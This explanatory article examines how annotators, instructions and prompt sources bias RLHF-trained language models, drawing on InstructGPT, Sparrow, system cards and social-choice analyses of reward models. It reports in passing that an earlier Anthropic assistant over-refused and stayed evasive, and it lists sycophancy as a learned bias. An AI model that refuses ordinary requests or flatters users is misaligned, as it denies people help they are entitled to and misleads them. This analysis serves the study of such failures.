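# Annotator and researcher bias in the training and evaluation of instruction-following language models

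## How human judgements train and test a language model

An instruction-following language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a computer program that takes a request in ordinary language (a prompt) and generates an answer. Nobody has a formula for what makes an answer good, so the developer (the organisation that trains the model) relies on the judgement of paid annotators, whom some papers call labelers or raters. They write answers for the model to imitate, or pick the better of two answers that the model has generated. Training then makes the model more likely to produce the kinds of answers they wrote or preferred. The developer commonly tests the trained model by having annotators judge its answers, so a habit of judgement shared by the annotators used in training and testing can shape the model and then go unnoticed in the test. Researchers study how much of a model's behaviour comes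 from such habits, and how much comes from the decisions of the people who recruit the annotators and write their instructions.

### From predicting text to answering requests

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer runs a neural network over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web, and adjusts the network to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) more accurately. The pretrained model is good at continuing text, which is a different skill from answering. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the difference with the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a pretrained model, continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida, a law on internet gambling and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had further training of the kind described below, named Bush,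 gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

Supervised fine-tuning is the next step. Annotators write example answers to a set of prompts, and the developer continues the same next-token training on these demonstrations, usually counting only the answer towards the loss. Early recipes used around ten thousand examples, which is enough to teach the question-and-answer format and some basic skills. But a demonstration contains only one acceptable answer and no information about what would have been worse. Good demonstrations are also slow to write. People find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one, and the rest of the process relies on this.

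### Comparisons, rewards and reinforcement learning

Lambert illustrates style with the prompt "How can I improve my sleep quality?" One answer is a single sentence recommending a regular bedtime, no late caffeine and a quiet, dark bedroom. Another has headings, a numbered list for tonight, a bulleted list of daily habits and a closing rule of thumb. An annotator reads both and marks the one that better fits the labelling instructions, the developer's written account of what counts as a good answer. Thousands of such choices make up the preference data. The chosen answer can be incorrect, because it only has to be better than the alternative. On some interfaces, annotators also rate how strong their preference is, on a scale of up to eight points, but developers have generally reduced this rating to a win or loss before training.

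Annotators cannot judge every answer that a model produces during training, so the developer builds a stand-in for them. This is the reward model, typically a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number, the reward. The usual way to connect rewards with choices is the Bradley–Terry model, under which the probability that an annotator prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference between their rewards:

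P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A's reward exceeds B's by 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + e^−1) ≈ 1/1.37 ≈ 0.73, so it predicts that annotators will choose A 73% of the time. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the predictions.

To fit the reward model, the developer uses the formula to calculate the probability that the current model assigns to each recorded choice, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. The penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen answer's reward is 1 higher than the rejected answer's, and about 1.31 when it is 1 lower. Training lowers the total penalty, which pulls the rewards of chosen answers above those of rejected ones. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the formula as a local approximation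 and denies that it commits anyone to the view that human values are a single number or follow a logistic curve. The reward represents whatever the annotators were responding to on the prompts they saw, which may include the headings in the long answer about sleep.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model against this score. The language model generates answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Without a constraint, the language model would drift towards odd text that scores well, because the reward model is accurate only for answers like those it was trained on. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned starting model. A setting usually written β (beta) controls the size of the penalty, and a larger β keeps the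 model closer to its starting point. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, which made this sequence of demonstrations, comparisons and reinforcement learning the standard recipe.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a variant of RLHF that skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best possible solution to the RLHF problem can be written as an equation linking rewards to the language model's own probabilities. Substituting that equation into the preference formula removes the reward, so the developer can fit the language model directly to the annotators' choices. DPO is simpler than training with a reward model, but it depends on the annotators just as much.

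The other variant, AI feedback, replaces the annotator with a language model. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) gave a model a prompt, two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer fitted the principle better. The model's choices replaced human judgements about harmlessness, but people still judged helpfulness. People also still influenced the harmlessness judgements, because Anthropic researchers wrote the principles. They wrote about ten, and say they chose them in a "fairly ad hoc and iterative way".

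RLHF is now only one part of training after pretraining. For mathematics and code, developers also reward answers that a program, rather than an annotator, can verify. Language models write much of the demonstration data. According to Lambert, frontier companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, though the exact mix of human and AI judgements used to train their current models is not public.

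### Agreement and win rate

An obvious check on annotators' judgements is how often two annotators agree, which is called inter-annotator agreement. If two people each judge the same 100 pairs of answers and choose the same winner in 73 of them, their agreement is 73%. Real figures are close to this. Ouyang and colleagues report 72.6% among the annotators who produced InstructGPT's training data, and cite 73% among researchers comparing summaries in an earlier project.

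Two annotators choosing at random would agree 50% of the time, so 73% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic that corrects for chance, is about 0.46 here, where 1 is perfect agreement ((0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50)). The percentage alone is also not enough to tell which of several quite different situations produced it. Suppose that all comparisons are equally hard, that one answer in each pair is more popular, and that each annotator independently picks it 84% of the time. Two annotators then agree when both pick the popular answer or both pick the other one, which happens 73% of the time (0.84² + 0.16²), and each annotator departs from the majority in about one judgement out of six. But comparisons are not equally hard, and agreement would also be 73% if everybody agreed on 46 pairs out of 100 and chose at random on the other 54.

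Developers should not always want high agreement among annotators. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, points out that agreement is a sensible check when annotators are supposed to converge on something, such as a fact or the developer's own standard. It is not appropriate when annotators are meant to represent the varied opinions of a population, because a faithful sample of people who differ ought to disagree.

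Developers also use human preferences to test the finished model. A win rate is the share of comparisons in which judges prefer a model's answer to another model's, so 50% means a draw. Annotators preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3, the pretrained model it was built on, in 85% of comparisons. A win rate depends on the models compared, the prompts and the judges, and it does not record why the judges preferred an answer. To guard against a model that merely suits the tastes of those who trained it, developers sometimes use held-out annotators, who produced none of the training data. Developers increasingly use another language model as the judge.

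### Random error and systematic bias

Annotators make both random and systematic errors. A tired or distracted annotator may click on the wrong answer, and is about equally likely to err in either direction. This random error weakens the reward model's signal, but it averages out over many judgements. With 100 judgements of evenly matched answers, chance typically moves the result by about five percentage points, and with 10,000 by about half a point. Systematic bias pushes judgements in the same direction, so it does not average out. If annotators choose the longer of two equally good answers 55% of the time, collecting more judgements from the same people measures that preference more precisely but does not remove it.

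"Bias" here includes a preference for length, bullet points, flattery or a confident tone, as well as prejudice against a group of people. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) treats labelling as a form of measurement whose result depends on the item, the annotator and the circumstances.

*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) gives a small example of systematic disagreement, with a language model as the annotator. The model graded how specific students' study goals were, from 0 to 2, in ten conversations that experts had also graded. Its grades differed from the experts' on seven of the ten, and were one point higher each time. Random errors would have gone in both directions. The model's explanation for one of these grades suggested that the grade was higher because the model gave credit for goals being measurable and actionable,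 which the instructions had not distinguished from being specific. Revising the instructions brought the grades much closer to the experts'. The exercise did not test whether the experts were right.

Annotators can disagree without any of them making a mistake. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model that uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping consistent differences between groups. On synthetic data, it recovered the true labels better than methods that treat all disagreement as error. A bias that annotators share is harder to detect, because it leads them to agree with one another and so doesn't show up in agreement statistics.

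Training can also amplify annotators' preferences. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues start from, RLHF multiplies the odds of one answer against another by e raised to the difference in their rewards divided by β. Two answers to the sleep question might differ only in length, and the starting model might be equally likely to produce either. If annotators prefer the longer one 55% of the time, its reward is higher by about 0.2. With β at 1, the trained model would also produce the longer answer 55% of the time. With β at 0.1 it would do so 88% of the time, and with β at 0.05, 98% of the time. Real training runs only approximate this formula, but it shows how a preference too slight for any one annotator to notice could determine what the model does almost every time.

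Bai and colleagues at Anthropic report that their earlier assistant often refused controversial questions and, after an objectionable request, could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. They attribute this to crowdworkers who had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. This is the developer's own explanation and no controlled comparison supports it, but rewarding evasive replies would be expected to make a model more evasive.

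Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is "high-noise and low-bias", while AI feedback is low-noise and high-bias because a model applies its leanings very consistently. Human data is low-bias only relative to AI feedback, since the same book lists verbosity, formatting habits and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy) among the biases to watch for when collecting preferences from people.

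Bias enters through decisions that every developer has to make. Coyne observes that technical reports often give only partial reasons for these decisions, or none. Developers must choose who judges the responses, and a sleep physician and a student paid by the task may choose different advice. They must also decide what to tell the judges, since asking for thorough answers favours longer replies than asking for direct ones. The choice of prompts also matters because, if none calls for a brief answer, the comparisons don't show how the reward model will score brevity when a person or business using the model needs it.

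The remaining decision is who or what tests the trained model. Judges who share the training annotators' preference for long answers will report a high win rate, which will look like evidence of quality. The judges' instructions can also change the results. When Bai and colleagues compared their models, they told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. They say this is why a model trained on human feedback for both helpfulness and harmlessness did not differ more in its harmlessness score from one trained for helpfulness alone.

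## What OpenAI disclosed about InstructGPT's annotators, instructions and prompts

OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT documents all of these decisions for one model. In a section titled "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues trace the model's behaviour to the contractors who judged its answers, the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and the customers who sent in prompts. They add that OpenAI's customers did not represent everyone who uses language models or is affected by them. They aimed to show that the method can fit a model to a particular group for a particular application, and they don't claim that the contractors, researchers or customers are the right source of preferences. The appendices describe the group used for InstructGPT in enough detail to show where its tastes, and the researchers' own, could have influenced the model.

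### Choosing about forty annotators

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. The contractors wrote the demonstrations, ranked the model's answers and later carried out the main evaluations. The researchers kept the team small to stay in close contact with people who did the work full-time.

Candidates took a screening test with four parts. They marked which prompts and answers in a prepared set were sensitive, meaning that they could provoke strong negative feelings, for example by being toxic, sexual, violent or political. They ranked several answers to customers' prompts by overall quality. They wrote answers to a few prompts that called for tact, and the researchers graded those answers from 1 to 7. They also said which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech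 for. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, so it used this self-assessment to build a team that could recognise such speech across many groups.

The researchers did the marking and ranking themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them. They set soft cutoffs of 75% agreement on both tasks and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers, but made the final choice subjectively. The agreement cutoff was close to the 73% that researchers comparing summaries had reached among themselves, although the tasks differ. It would exclude careless candidates, but also careful ones whose standards differed from the researchers'. Excluding the careful ones is a problem only if the annotators are meant to represent people other than the researchers.

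Nineteen contractors, fewer than half the team, answered a voluntary, anonymous demographic survey. Ten identified as Southeast Asian and six as White, though respondents could choose more than one ethnicity. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22% of those who gave a nationality and Americans 17%, with one person from each of seven other countries. About three-quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or over, and 17 of the 19 had a degree. Ouyang and colleagues describe the annotators as mostly from the United States or Southeast Asia, which matches the survey only if Bangladesh counts as Southeast Asia. The ethnicity question apparently had no South Asian option. In a sample this small, each person accounts for about five percentage points, and the contractors who did not reply may have differed from those who did. The survey also doesn't link annotators' backgrounds to their judgements,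 so it cannot show whether another panel would have ranked the answers differently.

To limit cost, OpenAI had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each. The contractor usually ranked four to nine answers to a prompt, and the researchers split the ranking into pairs. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 pairs and nine give 36. If a contractor ranks nine answers from longest to shortest, the reward model receives 36 examples in which the longer answer is preferred, all from one person and one prompt.

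The training set for the reward model contained 33,207 prompts. Each prompt produced 6 to 36 pairs of responses, for a total of about 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs before the researchers dropped ties. If 40 contractors had divided the work equally, each would have handled about 830 prompts and 5,000 to 30,000 pairs.

These pairs are far from independent. When the researchers shuffled them all into one dataset, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging the penalty over them, so a ranking of nine answers counts no more than a ranking of four. Averaging doesn't add independent judgments, though. Even a million pairs would come from about 33,000 rankings, most of them each made by a single person.

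Reinforcement learning could then exaggerate any preference the rankings had in common. OpenAI set the penalty β at 0.02. In the ideal solution, this would turn a 55% preference for the longer of two equally good answers into a preference of more than 99.9%. OpenAI stopped training after 256,000 generated answers, and a real run need not come near the ideal solution, but the penalty was too weak to guarantee that a slight preference would not grow much stronger.

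### Different priorities for training and testing

The researchers revised the labelling instructions throughout the project as they worked out what they wanted to measure and learned which wording confused people. They also used a shared chat room to answer annotators' questions about difficult cases. All 19 survey respondents agreed that the instructions made clear what to do. Clear instructions help annotators apply the researchers' standard consistently, whether or not that standard is a good one.

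The largest change that Ouyang and colleagues report is in the annotators' priorities. When producing training data, annotators put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because these are what the researchers say they really care about. Training the model with the same priorities would have meant teaching it to refuse some requests. The researchers left this for later work, partly because risks vary by application and partly because the model might start refusing innocent requests too.

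Suppose a customer asks for an advertisement claiming that a herbal tea cures diabetes. An annotator following the training priorities would have reason to prefer the more persuasive advertisement, while one following the evaluation priorities should prefer an answer that avoids the false claim. The evaluation instructions allowed annotators to prefer an answer that was slightly less truthful or harmless if it was much more helpful and the task was not in a high-stakes area such as medical advice, legal advice, therapy or loan applications. The tea advertisement would probably fail the last condition.

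OpenAI tested how the trained model behaved when asked for something harmful. The researchers gave the models sentences to complete and scored the results with Perspective API, an automatic toxicity detector. Without any instruction about tone, the largest InstructGPT model and GPT-3 were about equally toxic, at 0.234 and 0.231. With an instruction to be respectful, InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3, at 0.196 against 0.233. But with an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT was more toxic, at 0.400 against 0.285. A model of the same size trained only on demonstrations scored 0.256 on this last test, so the increase came with the reinforcement learning.

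One would expect this from a reward that puts the user's request first. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that the model's tendency to follow harmful instructions may be its greatest limitation. However, they did not train a second model with the priorities reversed, so some of the increase may come from a general improvement in following instructions, which annotators with other priorities would also have rewarded.

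The change of priorities makes the evaluation somewhat more independent of training. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons even though the judges applied an order of priorities that its training data had not followed. But the order only matters when the criteria conflict, and serious conflicts over harm were probably uncommon on these prompts. Annotators marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, and most of the specific harms they looked for were too rare in the evaluation to reveal a significant difference between models. The 85% figure therefore mostly reflects ordinary requests.

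Another instruction may have taught the model to hedge. The researchers asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed. It replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, listed factors such as the cannonball's size and density, and offered several outcomes. The researchers thought the pumpkin would probably explode. They suspect that such answers arose partly because they had told annotators to reward "epistemic humility", the reward model learned to score hedged answers highly, and reinforcement learning then trained InstructGPT to produce them.

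Ouyang and colleagues offer that explanation only as a suspicion, though each step is plausible. They picked the prompt to illustrate the fault, did not count how often it occurred, and had no model trained without the instruction for comparison. Their own example also suggests a rival explanation. GPT-3 answered the same question by saying that the pumpkin is a strong magnet and would pull the cannonball in. An annotator choosing between that answer and InstructGPT's hedge would hardly need a rule about humility to prefer the hedge. If the training comparisons often paired a hedge with a confident mistake, annotators would have favored hedging under almost any instructions.

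The instructions for the final evaluation discouraged hedging about false premises. If a user asked why Hillary Clinton went to jail, annotators were to prefer an answer that rejected the premise over one that called the matter unclear. For borderline cases, the instructions told annotators to ask which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant who was trying to help them.

The researchers also used the idea of a customer assistant to measure harm. At first, annotators marked whether an answer was potentially harmful. The researchers dropped this measure because it required too much speculation about how somebody would use the text. They asked narrower questions instead, such as whether the answer denigrated a protected group or would be inappropriate from a customer assistant. These questions are easier to answer, but the one about a customer assistant assumes a particular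 role for the model. A blunt reply or a strong opinion might suit someone using the model privately and still seem inappropriate from a company's assistant.

### Prompts from a waitlist

InstructGPT also failed when a question contained a false assumption. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered theories attributed to "some experts". The researchers blame this on the prompts rather than the instructions, because few training prompts contained false premises.

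OpenAI began by asking annotators to invent prompts, because customers rarely sent GPT-3 the kind of direct instructions the project needed. Some prompts were tasks the annotator chose, some came with worked examples, and others were based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. A first InstructGPT model, trained only on demonstrations, went into beta in early 2021. Customers then sent it prompts through the Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told them that OpenAI might use their prompts for training. The researchers excluded prompts from customers' live products because informed consent was harder to get there.

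For most of the project, people could become customers only through a waitlist. OpenAI's employees supplied the first names on it, which, as Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge, skewed the customers towards the employees' networks. The researchers removed near-duplicate prompts and limited each user to 200 (an appendix puts the limit at roughly 200 per organisation). No single user could therefore supply as much as 1% of the customer prompts used for the reward model. The average was about five prompts per user, which implies around 5,000 customers. The limit kept a few heavy users from dominating, but it could not bring in people who had never got onto the waitlist.

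The balance between annotators' and customers' prompts changed from one stage of training to the next:

| Training stage | Prompts | Written by annotators | Sent by customers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | 11,295 (89%) | 1,430 (11%) |
| Comparisons for the reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 (20%) | 26,584 (80%) |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 (100%) |

The demonstration dataset had the largest share of prompts written by annotators, partly because the researchers could turn one set of worked examples into several prompts. These prompts were long and their answers short. Demonstrations averaged 38 tokens for annotators' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. The supervised stage, which produces the model that reinforcement learning starts from, therefore consisted mostly of brief answers to tasks that annotators had thought up.

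Annotators also sorted the customers' prompts by use. The examples below are based on ones that the researchers made up to resemble real requests:

| Use | Share of prompts | Example |
|---|---:|---|
| Generation | 45.6% | Write a story about a bear who befriends a seal |
| Open question answering | 12.4% | Who built the Statue of Liberty? |
| Brainstorming | 11.2% | Suggest ten science fiction books |
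| Chat | 8.4% | Continue a conversation as a sarcastic chatbot |
| Rewriting | 6.6% | Make a very formal text more light-hearted |
| Summarisation | 4.2% | Summarise a text for a second-grade student |
| Classification | 3.5% | Rate how sarcastic a text is |
| Other | 3.5% | Continue an unfinished sentence |
| Closed question answering | 2.6% | What is the moral of this story? |
| Extraction | 1.9% | List the place names in an article |

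Nearly half of the prompts asked for new text, such as stories and advertisements, and at least 96% of the data was in English. This mix reflects early customers trying out a writing tool and differs from later records of chatbot use. The annotators judged each request without knowing who had sent it or where the answer would appear, so they had to guess what the customer intended. That intention could conflict with the interests of the people using the customer's product. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a customer who wants to maximise the time people spend on its platform.

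The comparison with FLAN and T0, two collections of public language datasets rewritten as instructions, comes closest to an experiment on the choice of prompts. The researchers trained one copy of the largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from FLAN and another on about a million from T0. Annotators compared each model with a baseline, the GPT-3 model trained only on the annotators' demonstrations. They preferred the FLAN model to the baseline in 29.8% of comparisons, the T0 model in 26.8% and InstructGPT in 73.4%. In direct comparisons, they preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78% of the time and to the T0 model 79% of the time.

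Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to the tasks. Public datasets favour classification and question answering, which a program can mark, but these made up only about 18% of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up 57%. They also think the public datasets lack variety. Reinforcement learning cannot explain the whole gap, since the baseline trained only on demonstrations also beat the models trained on public datasets, with roughly one-eightieth as many examples. But the datasets differed in their answers as well as their prompts. OpenAI's contractors wrote the demonstrations under its instructions, and people from the same team then judged the results on prompts from the same source as the training data.

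On some public tasks, InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3. Reinforcement learning without added pretraining text reduced the largest model's score on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test, from GPT-3's 64.3 to 43.7. On DROP, which requires reasoning over a paragraph, the score fell from 27.5 to 13.1. Part of the drop may reflect style, because both tests are scored by comparing the wording with a reference answer, so a correct answer with extra words loses points. Mixing ordinary pretraining text back into the training raised the SQuAD score to 59.9, but the DROP score only to 15.2. A developer that tested only on its customers' prompts would have seen the gains but not these losses.

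### Testing on other annotators

OpenAI also asked held-out annotators, who had produced none of its training data, to evaluate InstructGPT. They too came from Upwork and Scale AI, but they did not take the screening test. They preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the training annotators. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the model was not simply overfitting to its training annotators' preferences, though they call the experiment preliminary and say that broader groups of users need more study.

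The conclusion holds for the people tested. The experiment used new judges and did not screen them, but they came from the same vendors, and therefore from a similar pool of people willing to do this work. They also still evaluated prompts from OpenAI's customers by a standard that OpenAI's researchers had written. The experiment compared InstructGPT with a weak baseline, GPT-3, which often failed to attempt the task at all. Almost any judge would notice that, so the comparison provides little evidence about finer preferences, such as whether somebody outside this pool would prefer a cautious answer to a direct one, or a long answer to a short one.

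The held-out annotators, who had not been screened for agreement with the researchers, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the training annotators. Agreement also depends on how different the answers are, and the two groups may have judged different comparisons, so these figures don't show that the screening was useless.

The researchers also repeated the comparison on prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, because InstructGPT's training prompts were written for a model that follows instructions and so put GPT-3 at a disadvantage. The results were similar, although the larger InstructGPT models did slightly worse. This was a fair check on the style of the prompts, but all the prompts still came from OpenAI's customers.

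A separate experiment tested the reward model. The researchers divided the training annotators into five groups, trained a reward model on the choices of four, and measured how well it predicted the choices of the fifth. They did this for each group in turn. The reward models predicted 72.4% of choices by annotators they had trained on and 69.6% of choices by the group left out. (An appendix attaches these two figures to the opposite groups, but the main text calls the result a small decrease, which fits only this order.)

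Chance would give 50%, so the reward models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing with unfamiliar annotators. They also predicted those annotators' choices almost as often as two annotators agree with each other. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than individual quirks. But every annotator in the experiment had passed the screening, including those in the group left out, and the experiment can't detect a taste that all the groups share. If all five groups favoured long answers, for example, a reward model that had learned to favour them would predict the fifth group's choices more accurately, and the shared bias would be mistaken for success.

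The researchers also used the reward model to help choose which models to compare in the final tests. GPT-3 follows instructions better when suitable text comes before the prompt, so two of the researchers held a competition to write this prefix. Each spent an hour experimenting, and the prefix that earned GPT-3 the highest reward won. InstructGPT beat GPT-3 with this prefix in 71% of comparisons. For FLAN and T0, the researchers saved several versions during training and used the ones that the reward model scored highest. They trained the demonstration-only model for 16 passes through the data, although its error on held-out demonstrations began to rise after the first, because reward scores and human ratings were still improving.

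These choices gave the rival models the best available chance of pleasing OpenAI's annotators, so they were not unfair. But the annotators' preferences influenced both which versions of the rivals were compared and how they were judged, so the results cannot show how the models would rank under another group's standard. For instance, a prefix chosen to produce short, direct answers might have lost with these annotators but won with others.

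### Sparrow and the system cards of 2026

*Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that answered questions with evidence from web searches. The researchers turned their goals into 23 short rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice". They showed an annotator one rule at a time, asked the annotator to try to get the model to break it, and then asked whether it had. In a separate task, annotators chose the answer they thought best. InstructGPT's annotators, by contrast, had to settle conflicts between helpfulness, truth and harm within a single ranking. Sparrow's rules put more of the researchers' standard in writing, where outsiders can dispute it, although annotators still sometimes disagreed about whether the model had broken a rule. The paper also reports that an independent committee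 reviewed the study, including rates of pay, and that annotators could skip upsetting tasks without penalty. An appendix gives statistics on the annotators' demographics.

For current models, developers publish system cards, which deal mainly with tests of capability and safety. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, opens with results from pre-release evaluations. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 does include a section on crowd workers in its introduction. The blogger thezvi, reviewing that card in *Claude Opus 5*, skipped the introduction because it was unchanged as usual. In earlier cards, Anthropic wrote that it recruits workers through data-work platforms to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour, and that it uses only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working conditions.

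The section on data and training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does not mention annotators. It describes diverse datasets, filtering and reinforcement learning, and explains that reasoning helps the model follow OpenAI's guidelines and policies. OpenAI has published some of these in its Model Spec, but that document describes how a model should behave, not what instructions annotators received or how they applied them.

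OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which European law requires, gives a little more detail. OpenAI and its vendors created data for a wide variety of tasks, and "experienced professionals" helped produce examples of real office and knowledge work. OpenAI may also train on people's conversations with ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, depending on their privacy settings, and it used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic data. The summary does not give the number or nationalities of the people who created or judged data, or explain how OpenAI or its vendors selected them or what instructions they followed.

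## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

OpenAI pooled the rankings of about forty contractors and fitted one reward model to them. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to pooled choices assumes that they all came from one person who has a fixed reward for each answer but chooses somewhat randomly. If annotators want different things, that assumption is false, and the fitted rewards are some compromise between their preferences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out what that compromise is in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

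"Hidden context" is anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not given to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, because the reward model receives only the prompt and the answers. Another is the standard the annotator applied, if some annotators chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one.

### The answer with the most wins

An answer's Borda count is the share of annotators who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate a point for every rival a voter ranks below it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted rewards rank answers by Borda count, provided that annotators compare all pairs equally often, the data is unlimited, and the reward model can give any answer any reward.

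The proof relies on a property of the fitted model. When the total penalty is as low as possible, the number of wins the model predicts for each answer equals the number it actually had. Raising an answer's reward increases its predicted wins against every rival, so an answer with more actual wins must have a higher reward. (Developers often add a small penalty on large rewards, which changes the numbers but not the order.)

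Suppose that annotators compare three answers to the question about sleep. Answer A is a single sentence, B is a short paragraph and C is a long guide with headings. Sixty percent of the annotators like brevity and rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40% want some explanation and rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by 60 to 40, which gives it 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 wins. B gets 0.4 against A and 1.0 against C, because everybody prefers it to C, for a total of 1.4. C gets 0.4. B therefore receives the highest reward, although most annotators prefer A.

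Solving the equations for this example gives rewards of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, and these predictions:

| Comparison | Annotators who prefer the first answer | Prediction of the fitted model |
|---|---:|---:|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

The model reproduces each answer's total but gets every individual comparison wrong. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) proves that fitting finds the closest approximation the formula allows, but here that approximation reverses the majority preference between A and B. Reinforcement learning then widens the gap. With β at 0.1 and a starting model equally likely to write A or B, the ideal solution would produce B about 21 times as often as A. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, it would always produce B. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) calls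 this the maximal Borda rule.

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same pattern, in which five people rank three colours, and calls the result counterintuitive. But B is a reasonable winner, because nobody ranks it last, while 40% of annotators rank A last, and a developer might well want the compromise. The more serious objection is that the result also depends on choices about the data that are unrelated to whether A is better than B.

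### Changing the winner without changing anyone's mind

If annotators never see C, they compare only A and B, and A wins by 60 to 40. Even when they do see C, A gets the highest reward whenever they compare A with C and B with C each less than half as often as A with B.

Adding answers can also change the winner. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study what happens when a dataset contains near-duplicates, such as two answers that differ by a synonym. In the sleep example, B beats each added long guide unanimously, while A beats it with only 60% of annotators. With k interchangeable copies of C, A wins only if the first group makes up more than (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the annotators. The threshold is a half without C, two-thirds with one copy and three-quarters with two.

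This matters because the language model usually writes the answers that annotators compare. If the fine-tuned model tends to write long guides, they will appear in many of the comparisons and raise the reward of whatever beats them most reliably. Procaccia and colleagues tested the effect on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the rewards significantly more under standard fitting than under their own method, which gives less weight to answers that resemble others. But their method requires a measure of resemblance, so somebody has to decide whether two answers that differ only in tone are near-copies.

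The mix of annotators can also change the winner. With all three answers in the data, A overtakes B once the first group makes up more than two-thirds of the annotators. For InstructGPT, OpenAI screened applicants for agreement with its own researchers. If a developer did the same with 100 applicants, split 60 to 40 between the two groups, and its researchers liked brevity, everyone in the first group might pass. A would then win if more than ten of the other 40 failed.

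Annotators who understood the system could also change the winner by misreporting their preferences, a weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If the first group pretended to prefer C to B, B's total would fall from 1.4 to 0.8 and A would win. Contractors paid by the task have little reason to do this, but people who care how a chatbot treats a political subject might do it.

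### What comparisons leave out

A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not how much the choice mattered to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a developer who uses customer feedback to train a chatbot that advises high school students on applying to college. Most customers come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Training on their choices slightly improves the chatbot for them but removes information that poorer students need to work out whether they can afford college.

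Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method using only comparisons can always rank answers correctly by their average benefit, however much data it has. In their example, half of the annotators think answer B is 3 points better than answer A, and the other half think B is 1 point worse, so B is better by 1 point on average. In a second population, half think B is 1 point better and the other half think B is 3 points worse, so A is better by 1 point on average. Both populations split 50–50 when they compare the answers, so the two cannot be distinguished from the comparisons alone.

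More reassuringly, they also prove that the rewards do follow average benefit if hidden context affects every answer in the same way, like random noise with the same spread. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting this condition, but it isn't met when a subject matters a great deal to one group and hardly at all to another.

Real training also departs from the theorem's assumptions. OpenAI collected only one contractor's label for most comparisons, so there was usually no vote on a pair. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that RLHF respects majorities when a single evaluator labels each comparison, but the majority on each pair is then just the one annotator who judged it. If a different annotator judged each of the three pairs in the sleep example, B would win both its comparisons 40% of the time and A would win both of its comparisons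 36% of the time. In the remaining 24%, each answer would win once.

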